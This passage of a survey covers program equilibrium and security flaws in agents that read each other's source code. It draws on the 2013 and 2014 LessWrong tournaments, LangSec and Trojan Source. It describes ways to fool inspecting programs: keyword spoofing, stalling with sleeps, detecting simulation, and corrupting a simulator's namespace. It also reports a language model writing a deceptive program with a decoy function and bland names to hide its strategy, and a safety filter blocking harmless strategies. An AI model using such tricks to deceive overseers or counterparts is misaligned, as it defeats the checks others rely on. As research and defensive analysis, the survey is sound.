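# Security flaws in programs that inspect each other's source code: proof checkers, interpreters and resource limits

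## Programs that read each other's source code

A source-reading agent is a program that receives another program's source code as input and uses it to choose an action in a game. Economists and computer scientists have studied such programs since the 1980s, mostly under the names "program games" and "open-source game theory". A program that can inspect its counterpart can cooperate conditionally, and this cooperation can survive in games where players who cannot see each other's plans would betray each other. The agent does the inspection with ordinary software that compares the two texts, checks a mathematical proof about the other program, or runs the other program to see what it does. Inspection is a security problem as well as a problem in game theory because the input comes from a party that may gain from a wrong verdict.

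Few attacks on source-reading agents have been published. Most of the evidence about what can go wrong comes from software that does similar jobs and has a much longer record of failures: proof assistants (software for writing and checking formal proofs), interpreters (programs that run other programs) and parsers (programs that turn raw text into a structure a machine can use). Source-reading agents were mainly theoretical until language models could write them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had a model write Python programs that read an opponent's code before playing, and in some runs they told the model to deceive.

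### The game and its equilibrium

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs throughout are these, with the agent's own payoff first and the opponent's second:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Each player therefore does better by defecting, but if both defect for this reason, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would have got by cooperating.

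In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code and returns C or D, and the two outputs determine the payoffs. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, gave Filan the example of a charity that uses an AI system to divide its donations and could publish that system's code for other parties to read.

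*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the field's central definition. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. If U₁(p, q) is the first player's payoff when program p meets program q, then (p, q) is a program equilibrium when U₁(p′, q) ≤ U₁(p, q) for every program p′ the first player could submit, and the same holds for the second player.

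Mutual cooperation can pass this test. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect".

- The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.
- If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, and the program still in place defects.
- The player who switched now gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are worse than 2.

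The punishment needs no second round, because it is already in the code that the other player submitted. Cooperation is still only one possible outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects.

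### Three ways to recognise a cooperator

A source-reading agent's recognition routine decides whether an opponent counts as a cooperator. The program in the argument above uses an exact text match, which is about the simplest routine possible. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) named this program CliqueBot and credits earlier versions to Howard and McAfee in the 1980s.

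```
CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == own_source:
        return C
    return D
```

The routine compares two strings and returns yes or no. It never runs the opponent or works out what the code means. (An agent can hold a copy of its own source because a program can reproduce its own text, a standard programming trick.) If two people write their programs separately, the programs can both defect even though both people meant to cooperate. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space is enough to break the match, and so is writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of putting the cooperate case first.

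A routine that looks for a proof about the opponent's behaviour avoids this. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes one such agent, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), later called DupocBot. It searches only for proofs up to a fixed length k.

```
DupocBot[k](opponent_source):
    claim = "the opponent returns C when given DupocBot[k]'s source"
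    for each text t of at most k characters:
        if proof_checker(opponent_source, t, claim):
            return C
    return D
```

The search takes the opponent's source, the claim and a length limit k. It goes through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker, a program that decides whether a text is a valid formal proof of a given statement. If the checker accepts one, the search returns true and the agent cooperates. Nobody would search this way in practice, but Critch and colleagues expect their results to carry over to cleverer search methods. The proof checker is the only function in their paper that they do not write out; they describe what it should do and assume that it works as described.

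It is not obvious what DupocBot does against a copy of itself, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. It applies to formal systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can prove X.

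Let X be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". DupocBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of X, so "if X is provable, then X is true" follows from the code. By the theorem, X is then provable, so the search finds the proof and both copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues gave this argument for an agent with no limit on proof length. With a limit, k has to be large enough for the proof to fit, and Critch and colleagues show that the outcome is the same for large k.

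The pair is also stable. DupocBot returns C only when it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, so an opponent can score 2, 1 or 0 against it, but never 3.

The remaining approach is to use a simulator, an agent that runs its opponent and copies the opponent's answer. Barasz and colleagues observe that two naive simulators simulate each other without end. Oesterheld (2018) fixed this in *Robust program equilibrium* with the ε-grounded FairBot, which skips the simulation and cooperates with a small probability ε.

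```
GroundedFairBot[ε](opponent_source):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return run(opponent_source, input = own_source)
```

The routine runs the opponent's source code and returns whatever action that code returns. When two of these agents meet, each simulated copy may start another simulation, but eventually one copy reaches the ε case and returns C. Each copy above it then returns C too, so both real agents cooperate with certainty, though the chain of runs can be long when ε is small. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that opens with cooperation and then repeats the opponent's last move.

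An opponent that always defects meets cooperation with probability ε and defection otherwise, so it earns 3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average. An honest cooperator earns 2, so defecting gives no advantage as long as 1 + 2ε ≤ 2, which means ε can be at most 1/2. This limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022) gets a limit of 2/3 in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, for a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of the 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the table above.

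The same note shows that DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, even though DupocBot relies on proofs and the FairBot on simulation. CliqueBot cooperates with neither. Whether proof or simulation is usable depends on the opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be impossible, while a simulator only has to run the network.

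### Two kinds of error and what they cost

A recognition routine makes a false acceptance when it classes a defector as a cooperator, and a false rejection when it classes a cooperator as a defector or fails to reach a verdict on it.

An agent that falsely accepts a defector gets 0, instead of the 1 it would have got by recognising the defector and defecting too. The opponent gets 3 instead of 1.

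The effect of a false rejection depends on whether the cooperator predicts the agent's defection. If the cooperator predicts it from the agent's code, it defects too, and both get 1 instead of 2, as in the CliqueBot case with the stray space. If the cooperator fails to predict it, the cooperator has made a false acceptance and gets 0, while the agent gets 3, one point more than it would have got from mutual cooperation.

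Both errors appear in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that describes several designs for source-reading agents and how each one fails. One design tests an opponent by running it against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and accepts the opponent if it cooperates there. The post constructs a hostile program that beats this test by running its opponent on an empty input before choosing. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the hostile program also returns C and passes. The real agent tries to run the empty input as a program and crashes, and the hostile program defects whenever it catches a crash. The agent gets a payoff of 0 and the hostile program gets 3. Patching this trick would not help much, because any test that pits an opponent against a stand-in gives the opponent a chance to detect the stand-in.

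In the post's example of a false rejection, neither program is hostile. BudgetBot simulates its opponent for one second, copies the answer if there is one, and otherwise defects. Another agent inspects BudgetBot's code, correctly concludes that BudgetBot is willing to cooperate with cooperators, and cooperates. If simulating that agent takes longer than a second, BudgetBot defects anyway.

The three routines above differ greatly in how prone they are to these errors. CliqueBot accepts only exact copies of itself, so false acceptance is hardly a danger, but it rejects every cooperator with different text. DupocBot rejects any cooperator whose cooperation has no proof within k characters, and it accepts a defector only if the checker approves a false claim. The ε-grounded FairBot has a small built-in false acceptance rate. Against a constant defector it earns 1 − ε on average, so it loses a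 tenth of a point per game when ε is 0.1. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on the simulated opponent acting as the real one will.

A language model can also serve as the recognition routine by reading the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 published strategies would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. With the telltale class names hidden, the best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was wrong 12% of the time, although none of the strategies was written to fool a reader.

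### The threat model

The opponent's author knows the agent's code, because the rules of the game make it public to allow conditional cooperation. The author also writes all the input that the recognition routine will process, and can privately test any number of versions before submitting one.

In a program equilibrium, no player can earn more by switching to another program, even one written after studying the opponent's source code line by line. The proofs that CliqueBot and DupocBot are stable are therefore, in a sense, also security claims, though about idealised programs.

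An attacker may try to pass the inspection while defecting, which gives the higher payoff, 3, or merely to stop the inspection from finishing. The payoff from stopping it depends on what the agent does without a verdict. DupocBot defects in that case, so an attacker that defeats its search gets at most 1, no more than it could get by defecting openly. An attacker that cares only about payoffs therefore has no reason to stop the search, but one competing with the agent for rank might.

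Critch and colleagues also define CupodBot (or CUPOD), a mirror image of DupocBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. They set its limit to ten characters and pair it with a program that always defects. Although the opponent's defection is trivial to prove, no proof fits into ten characters, so CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. An opponent can therefore get CupodBot's cooperation by preventing it from completing the inspection. Even an opponent designed in good faith can benefit. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when DupocBot and CupodBot meet with equal limits, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

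Tennenholtz assumes that a player who submits a faulty program receives a very bad payoff and that all the other players receive a very good one. This sensibly discourages careless programming as long as a program's faults are its author's own doing. If an opponent's code can make the agent crash, the same rule would reward the attacker for causing the crash.

Some evidence suggests that program authors will try deception when asked to. In repeated games run by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, the language model Kimi K2 saw its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one, which is close to the position of the attacker described here. Programs written under instructions to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to contain feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The experiment used one model and ten runs per pairing, and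 a language model also wrote the opposing programs, so it provides little evidence about how DupocBot or a simulator would fare against a determined author.

### What the theorems assume

Every guarantee for a proof-based agent depends on soundness, which means that everything a proof system or checker accepts as proved is true. Critch and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their proof that DupocBot is never exploited. DupocBot cooperates because its checker approved a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if the checker is sound, the opponent does cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if no opponent can defect while the agent cooperates, and they prove that their own proof-based agent is unexploitable, assuming Peano arithmetic is sound. Without soundness, an agent can lose this protection completely. In an inconsistent system every claim has a proof,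 so proof-based agents cooperate with everybody, as Oesterheld notes.

Recent work has made the mathematics more rigorous. Duclaux and colleagues specify a concrete proof system, where earlier authors had only listed the properties it should have, and they checked their results with Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Those results hold for a search function that, by definition, returns true exactly when a short enough proof exists. A deployed agent instead relies on software to do the search, and that software must be correct. The agent must also receive the code that its opponent will actually run. Critch and colleagues assume that each agent carries a valid copy of its own source.

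The theorems also need programs that always halt, and authors handle this requirement in different ways. Tennenholtz uses a small language without loops, in which every program stops, and adds that in any other language a program must reach its action whatever the other players submit. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that all halt against one another. Oesterheld allows a program that never stops to be counted as a defector instead. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined when programs fail to halt, and restrict the programs they consider so that none can gain by strategically not halting.

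In theory, these conditions restrict which programs may enter. An implementation that accepts arbitrary code cannot check them in advance, because no general procedure can tell whether a given program will halt. It has to impose a time or step limit on the opponent from outside, and the agent needs an action ready for when the opponent reaches that limit.

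## Tournaments between programs that inspect each other

In 2013 Alex Mennen, a member of the web forum LessWrong, organized a tournament in which programs read each other's source code and then played the Prisoner's Dilemma. He had to set a time limit and decide what would happen to programs that exceeded it. According to Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, it is still the only open tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source.

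*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries, all functions in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each program played one round against each of the other 20 and had ten seconds per run to return C or D. Nobody could contribute to more than one entry, and the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

### The rule for programs that gave no answer

A program that crashed, ran out of time or returned anything other than C or D got the points it would have got by cooperating. Its opponent got the points it would have got if that program had defected. With the payoffs used here, which fit the tournament's scores, the possible results are these:

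| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent gives no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent gives no valid answer** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Failing to answer always earns one point less than defecting, so nobody has a reason to submit a program that fails on purpose. Making the opponent fail looks equally pointless, because it leaves a defector with 1 point and a cooperator with 0, the same as if the opponent had defected.

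The prize went to the highest total, though, and before the deadline a commenter objected that an entrant who has to finish ahead of the opponent does better with 1–0 than with 1–1. Mennen replied that the effect would be small with many entries. He also expected that a program that inspected its opponent closely enough to be tricked this way would probably cooperate if given the chance, so the trickster would miss an opportunity for cooperation.

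Suppose an agent defects and stalls an opponent that would have defected anyway. The agent still gets 1 point and the opponent gets 0 instead of 1, so the agent gains a point on that opponent and nothing on the other 19. If the opponent would have answered cooperation with cooperation, stalling gives the agent 1 instead of 2 and the opponent 0 instead of 2. The agent then gains one point on that opponent but loses one to each of the other 19. Stalling therefore helps only against opponents that would defect regardless, and then only if one of them finishes within a point or so of the agent.

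### How the entries misread each other

SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which came last with 20 points, looked for keywords in its opponents' code. A participant later worked out that it had cooperated with selbram's entry, which defected, because that entry's code contained the word "quine", the term for a program that outputs its own text. It would also have cooperated with a program that always defects, because such a program doesn't contain "quine", "eval" or "thread". (In Scheme, `eval` runs code that the program holds as data.) Anyone who had known about the "quine" keyword could have made the bot cooperate with a defecting program by adding the word to that program's code.

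Another entrant noticed before the deadline that their entry defected against a copy of itself and cooperated with a program that always defected, but they submitted their entry unchanged.

Most of the more ambitious entries simulated their opponents and had trouble with those that acted randomly. Four of the 21 programs, including the official top three, chose their action at random. If a simulator runs a coin-flipping program once and copies the answer, then a quarter of the time it gets C from the simulation and D in the real game. This happens even if the coin flipper's author knows nothing about the simulator.

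nshepperd's entry crashed. It ran the opponent to find out whether it would cooperate in return for cooperation, and for this nshepperd had written a substitute for `eval`. Racket, the Scheme system that ran the tournament, looks up the meaning of names in a table called a namespace. The substitute did not handle namespaces the way the real `eval` did, so the entry crashed whenever it simulated code that called `eval`. The opponents that call `eval` are mostly the ones that simulate others, so the crash cut the entry off from the very programs with which it might have reached an agreement. Nobody had attacked it. Under Mennen's rule each crash against a defector earned 0, and defecting by default would have earned 1.

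The post-mortem also found a more serious flaw: at Racket's interactive prompt, `eval` used one shared namespace by default. nshepperd realised that a simulated program could redefine names there and so corrupt the program simulating it, perhaps even forcing it to cooperate by rewriting `if`. No entry had done this, which seems to owe more to participants' unfamiliarity with Racket than to any defence. People had considered similar attacks. Before the deadline, a commenter had imagined a "PoltergeistBot" that would turn its simulator's Ds into Cs. Another participant had looked for a way to make simulators cooperate but gave up because they didn't know the programming environment well enough. The same participant also tried, without success, to pass information from one simulation to the next through the random number generator's seed.

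Some entries did behave differently in a simulation and in the game, and selbram's did so almost by accident. It imitated its opponent but first checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own text exactly. selbram meant the check to weed out programs that never simulate anybody. HonoreDB, whose entry fell for it, explained the likely side effect:

- A hand-written program usually makes a first copy of itself that works the same but differs slightly in its text. Every later copy is identical to the one before.
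- In the real game, selbram's entry receives the hand-written original, the check fails, and it defects.
- Inside an opponent's simulation, it receives a copy, the check succeeds, and it may cooperate.

HonoreDB's entry ran each opponent twice against a disguised program that always defected. It defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise copied what the opponent would do. It cooperated with selbram's entry, which defected against everyone in the official run. selbram had expected far more imitators and much more mutual cooperation.

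BloodyShrimp deliberately used a similar clue: it recorded the length of the opponent's code and defected if the length changed between levels of simulation, a sign that the opponent was passing along an edited copy of itself. This was meant to exploit sophisticated imitators, but most of BloodyShrimp's gains came from programs with simple tests like the one in Mennen's sample entry, which cooperated with anything that would cooperate with one particular CooperateBot. BloodyShrimp passed these tests because it cooperated with CooperateBots, though it gave up one point against each of them by doing so.

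### Did sleeping win?

Quinn's entry cooperated with CooperateBots, but against everyone else it slept for nine seconds and then defected. A single run finished within the ten-second limit, but an opponent that simulated it twice without setting a timer ran out of time. Quinn reasoned that anyone who ran the entry twice against something other than a CooperateBot would discover that it defects, so the entry would get only one point from them and might as well make them lose one. The code also contained a condition that could be true only if an opponent had removed the sleep before running it, which no opponent did.

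In the official run the entry came joint seventh. A participant in the discussion then ran the whole tournament another 100 times and published the means:

| Entry | Behaviour | Official score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | random, defects 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | random, 50–50 | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | random, 50–50 | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | imitates after a self-copy check | 34 | 36.15 |
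| BloodyShrimp | imitates after a length check | 34 | 34.37 |
| itaibn | random, with disguised code | 34 | 28.42 |
| Quinn | sleeps, then defects, except against CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| So8res | NateBot, a complex simulator | 33 | 32.93 |
| Three CooperateBots | always cooperate | 24, 26, 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 |
| nshepperd | simulates, crashes on `eval` | 25 | 26.55 |
| HonoreDB | two test runs, then imitates | 23 | 26.43 |
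| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | keywords | 20 | 24.24 |

Quinn's entry now came first. The sleep cannot have raised its score when an opponent timed out, because a defector gets 1 point whether its opponent stalls or defects. It could only have lowered rivals' scores. The runner-up in the reruns was selbram's entry, 0.93 points behind, so one lost point per run would have been just enough to decide the order. But selbram's official score of 34 is exactly what a constant defector earns from seven cooperators and thirteen defectors (7 × 3 + 13 × 1), so that entry cannot have lost a game to the time limit. HonoreDB's entry did time out against Quinn's, but it finished far from the top.

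Defecting explains much more. Quinn's official score of 33 comes from three games of mutual cooperation with CooperateBots (6 points), five games in which Quinn's entry defected and the opponent cooperated (15), and twelve games worth 1 point each. If the entry behaved the same way in the reruns, its mean implies about seven exploited opponents per run. The same calculation gives about five for selbram, not counting the CooperateBots. Quinn's entry probably exploited more opponents because it cooperated with CooperateBots, so it would pass a test like the one in the sample entry and could then defect.

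The sleep may even have lost Quinn's entry some points. Quinn noticed that HonoreDB's entry, which timed out against Quinn's, had cooperated with selbram's constant defector, and a defector scores 3 points when its opponent cooperates. But HonoreDB's entry made that mistake for a particular reason, and it would probably have defected against a plain defector.

### The 2014 tournament

The following year another forum member ran a successor in Haskell, a language chosen because its type system makes it easy to restrict what a program can do. Entries could no longer read source code. They could only run the opponent, against any program and from any history of play, and they had five seconds for each move. A match lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After all the entries had played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out and the remaining programs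 played again, until one was left or all those left tied. The organiser repeated the tournament 1,000 times with eleven entries.

Restricting the language did not remove every fault in the simulation code. While testing, a participant wrote a joke program that ran its opponent against a sample program called MirrorBot and then did the opposite of whatever the simulation returned. It beat another sample program, SmarterMirrorBot, by 500 points to 0, the largest margin possible. The fault was in the timer, which stopped an overlong simulation by raising an error signal but also caught every such signal, so timers misbehaved when one timed simulation ran inside another. The participant who traced the fault proposed a repair and warned that some results would still depend on which process finished first.

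Simulation did much better here than in 2013. In 963 of the 1,000 tournaments, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied for first place. All three used simulation to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. DefectBot never survived the first stage. Repeated play helps simulation in two ways. If an agent retaliates after a wrong prediction, the mistake affects a few rounds at worst, whereas in 2013 it affected the whole game. An agent that simulates only later rounds of the same match also avoids the endless regress of two programs simulating each other, because the chain stops at round 100.

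One entry, TwoFacedTitBot, tried to detect when it was being simulated. It ran its opponent against MirrorBot and cooperated if no answer came within 10 milliseconds. Its author reasoned that a naive simulator would get caught in an endless loop, so a slow answer suggested a simulation. If the answer came in time, the program played tit for tat but defected in the last round. It got through the first stage in 999 of the 1,000 tournaments but never won. Its author attributed its good showing to its resemblance to tit for tat, so the result is weak evidence about whether the disguise worked.

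CheeseBot falsely accepted TatForTit, which defected in round 98 after 97 rounds of mutual cooperation and won the match 298 to 293. CheeseBot simulated future rounds to catch this kind of defection, and its author could not at first explain why it had failed.

### What a ranking hides

TatForTit's defection lowered its score in the game against CheeseBot but helped it win tournaments. Cooperating throughout would have earned it 300 points. Defecting reduced its score by 2 points and CheeseBot's by 7. In the 32 tournaments where TatForTit survived the first stage and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot did not, the defection knocked CheeseBot out of the final three, and TatForTit went on to win.

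Oesterheld discusses this kind of incentive in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. When only rank counts, an entrant gains from an opponent's losses and may even give up points to cause them. He guesses that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma contests, because they offer no way to hurt an opponent without giving up much yourself. Quinn's sleep could hurt opponents at no loss to Quinn, but its small effect supports the guess. Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups, let each program play only the other group, and rank it only within its own, so that nobody competes for rank against an opponent they can harm. The drawback is that each program meets about half as many opponents, which in a field of 21 would leave ten or eleven.

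A prize for first place also favours entries with erratic scores, since a mediocre result wins no more than a bad one. The 2013 tournament had a single official run, so this may be the whole explanation for its top three. The two coin flippers among them scored about six and four points above their long-run means. The three CooperateBots behaved identically but finished up to four points apart. Glass cites the random top three as a sign of how thoroughly attempts at analysis had failed, but three of the top four entries in the reruns looked at their opponents in some way.

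Even 100 reruns remove only the effect of chance, because they use the same 21 programs. Constant defection did well in 2013 because so many of the other programs cooperated indiscriminately. A participant pointed out that a single entry able to detect and punish random programs could have overturned the result.

The larger gap for security is that the 2013 entrants, unlike the attacker in the threat model, wrote their programs having seen only general descriptions of the others on the forum. Each entrant also submitted only one version. No one broke a well-built simulator, but this is weak evidence that one would have withstood a better-informed attacker. None of the entries that participants describe searched for proofs, so the contest provides no evidence about proof-based agents.

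### Language models as authors and readers

To test how well language models read code, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name in the published strategies, not just the class names, with a random string, which doesn't change how the strategies behave. The error rate of o4-mini rose from 12% to about 16%. That of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 Nano, rose from 18% to 31%, even when it reasoned step by step. Models also did worse on strategies with a random element, which had caused problems for the simulators of 2013 too. A hostile author would choose misleading names rather than random ones, which only withhold information.

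Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments with deception are harder to interpret. Kimi K2 wrote each program in two steps, first a plan in prose and then the Python code, and rewrote it over ten successive matches. Every program received its opponent's current code as text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how much this text influenced each program's decisions and found that its influence peaked in the first match and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs drifted towards simple versions of tit for tat. A deceptive program therefore had little inspection to defeat after the first match, which may be part of the reason deception helped so little.

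The one deceptive program that they print in full comes from the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and can take each other's. The plan was to predict the opponent's next move exactly and to hide this in the code. It called for:

- a decoy function that looks like a simple greedy rule and never runs;
- comments describing the program as a slightly improved greedy rule;
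- helper functions copied from the opponent, to make the code look harmless.

The finished program has neither the decoy nor the comments. It simulates the opponent's reply openly, but with bland function names. According to the plan, the opponent's program inspected only one meaningless detail, not the deceiver's decision logic. GPT-4o, which classified the programs, read both the plan and the code, so its count of feints may include some that existed only in the plan. The experiments also do not measure how often such a plan deceives an inspecting program.

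Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner returned to the keyword search of 2013 in a further experiment. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar programs, and suggested methods such as counting the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code or judging it by its length. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated the round before. Unlike CliqueBot, programs that match this loosely can still cooperate when the opponent's code differs by a stray space. But both programs in every pair were written under the same cooperative instructions, and nobody submitted a defector padded with the right words.

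In Glass, each strategy is a short text in ordinary English instead of code. A language model reads both players' texts and decides whether the first player shares a sum of money or takes all of it. Nine strategies gave 81 decisions, which Claude Opus 4.6 made first. When two other models repeated the exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 decisions and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The disagreements were all over fine points, such as whether a strategy counted as subsidising defectors. In eight other cases, Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocked a harmless strategy, and an older model made the decision instead. For an agent that relied on Fable 5 alone, each block would have been a false rejection.

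The agreement is impressive, but the texts all describe their strategies honestly, and the payoffs give players a strong motive to write misleading ones. A strategy loses 3.43 units of utility when a reader wrongly decides to take from it, but only 0.68 when it shares with a player from whom it should have taken, so looking cooperative matters about five times as much as judging others well. A commenter on *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, the forum post that announced the contest, asked whether it would turn into adversarial prompt-writing, in which players address their text to the model that reads it, though none of Glass's nine strategies does this.

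## An opponent's source code as untrusted input

A recognition routine, like the part of a web browser or database that receives data from strangers, reads text that may be hostile and acts on it. In 2009 Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began developing language-theoretic security, or LangSec, an account of how such software fails. They set it out in 2011 in papers with Sergey Bratus and other colleagues, which deal with network software, databases and file formats. Applying their account to source-reading agents is an inference from ordinary software.

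In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues recommend that designers define a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings fixed by exact rules (a grammar). A parser then checks the complete input against the grammar before any other code uses it. Most programmers instead scatter checks through the code. According to LangSec's *Language-theoretic Security*, these checks do not match what the programmers assume about the data, and attackers exploit the difference.

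The parser should also be no more powerful than the language requires. The usual measure of power is the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1950s. It sorts languages by the kind of machine that can recognise them:

| Class of language | What the parser needs | Example | Can software always tell whether two grammars accept the same texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | a fixed amount of memory | a date | yes |
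| Deterministic context-free | a stack as well, but no guessing | nested brackets | yes |
| Context-free in general | a stack and guessing | palindromes | no |
| Context-sensitive | memory in proportion to the input | a number followed by that many letters | no |
| Recursively enumerable | a general-purpose computer, which may never answer | all programs that halt | no |

The last column matters when two programs have to read the same input in the same way. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) makes a small error here by treating every unambiguous context-free grammar as deterministic. Palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but a parser that reads from left to right has to guess where the middle is.

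An input that gets past the checks can do more than crash the program, as slides by Dullien (2011) explain. A program normally moves between states that its author planned for. Once an attacker has corrupted its memory, the same instructions run on meaningless data and lead to further states that nobody planned. Bratus called the result a "weird machine". Most inputs to it cause a crash, but a carefully chosen series can make it carry out a computation of the attacker's choice. *Musings* (Farrow, 2011) reports Bratus's finding that code in every Linux executable contains a complete general-purpose computer that an attacker can abuse.

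The namespace flaw in the 2013 tournament would have let a simulated opponent program its inspector in a similar way, without any memory corruption. Wallach (2025) points out in *Parsers* that a memory-safe language (roughly, any language except C and C++) prevents many attacks, but a faulty parser written in one can still lead to a wrong security decision. For an agent that reads its opponent's source code, that decision is whether to cooperate.

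### Matching text

CliqueBot rejects every cooperator whose text differs from its own. Before the 2013 tournament, a participant proposed a looser test, in which a program cooperates with any opponent whose first 117 characters match its own and otherwise follows some other strategy. The shared opening would contain the test, so authors could write the rest of their programs however they liked and the programs would still cooperate.

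Another participant objected that a program could keep the 117 characters and escape their effect, for example with an instruction to the C compiler that makes TRUE mean FALSE. That trick would be awkward, since such an instruction affects only the text below it. Scheme, the tournament's language, offers an easier way. A Scheme function can contain several expressions in a row, and it returns the value of the last one and discards the rest. A hostile author can therefore leave the first 117 characters intact, let them compute the move C, and add an expression that returns D.

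A test that accepts a passage anywhere in the text is even weaker, because the attacker also controls what comes before the passage. The attacker can put it inside a comment or a quotation, where it never runs. The 2013 entry that matched keywords had the same weakness, but with single words instead of passages.

Names cause similar trouble, because their definitions may lie outside the matched passage. Python 2 let a program assign a new value to `True`. Python 3 made `True` a reserved word, but a program can still redefine built-in functions such as `len`. The reader cannot be sure what a passage that calls one of these functions does without checking the rest of the program.

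Ignoring differences that look harmless is risky too. Since one stray space defeats CliqueBot, its author might decide to compare the texts without their spaces. Suppose the agent is this program, in a language like Python where indentation decides which lines belong to the `if`:

```
action = C
if without_spaces(opponent_source) != without_spaces(own_source):
    note = "different text"
    action = D
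return action
```

An opponent can submit the same program with the fourth line moved to the left margin. That line is then no longer part of the `if`, so the opponent always defects. The two texts are identical without spaces, so the agent cooperates and gets 0.

How strictly a program should match its opponent's source code is a small case of a long dispute about internet software. Jon Postel advised TCP implementations to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues object that this helps different programs work together but makes parsing less consistent and therefore less secure. In a program game, liberal matching lowers the rate of false rejections but may raise the rate of false acceptances.

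Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows source code to contain differences that people cannot see. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge described a family of attacks they called Trojan Source. Unicode has invisible control characters for mixing left-to-right text such as English with right-to-left text such as Arabic. An attacker can use them to make an editor display code in a different order from the one the compiler reads, so that what looks like part of a comment runs as code. The attacker can also give two functions names that look identical but differ in one character, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

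A routine that compares the underlying bytes detects differences between programs that look identical on a screen. The danger arises earlier, when a person reads a program on a screen and adds it to an agent's list of approved opponents. If the displayed text disguises what the program does, the agent will later find an exact match with the approved copy, and the program will defect.

A byte-by-byte search can miss forbidden words in Python code. Python converts certain alternative forms of a letter to the plain one when it reads a name, so an author can write `eval` in characters that the search doesn't match but that Python treats as `eval`.

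Comparing the whole program, byte for byte, avoids these attacks because any addition breaks the match. This assumes that the text the agent receives is the text that runs, that both copies run on the same interpreter with the same libraries, and that the comparison is implemented correctly. A participant in the 2013 discussion sketched CliqueBot with the Scheme test `eq?`, which for lists checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory. If the sources arrived as lists, two separately loaded copies of one program would fail this test and defect.

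Whole-program matching is hard to extend beyond identical copies. An agent can store the full texts of several other programs known to cooperate. But two different programs cannot each contain the other's full text, since each would have to be longer than the other. Storing a short fingerprint instead of the text doesn't help much, because adding one program's fingerprint to the other changes the other's fingerprint. For two different programs to recognise each other, at least one must use a method other than whole-text matching.

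### When two parsers disagree

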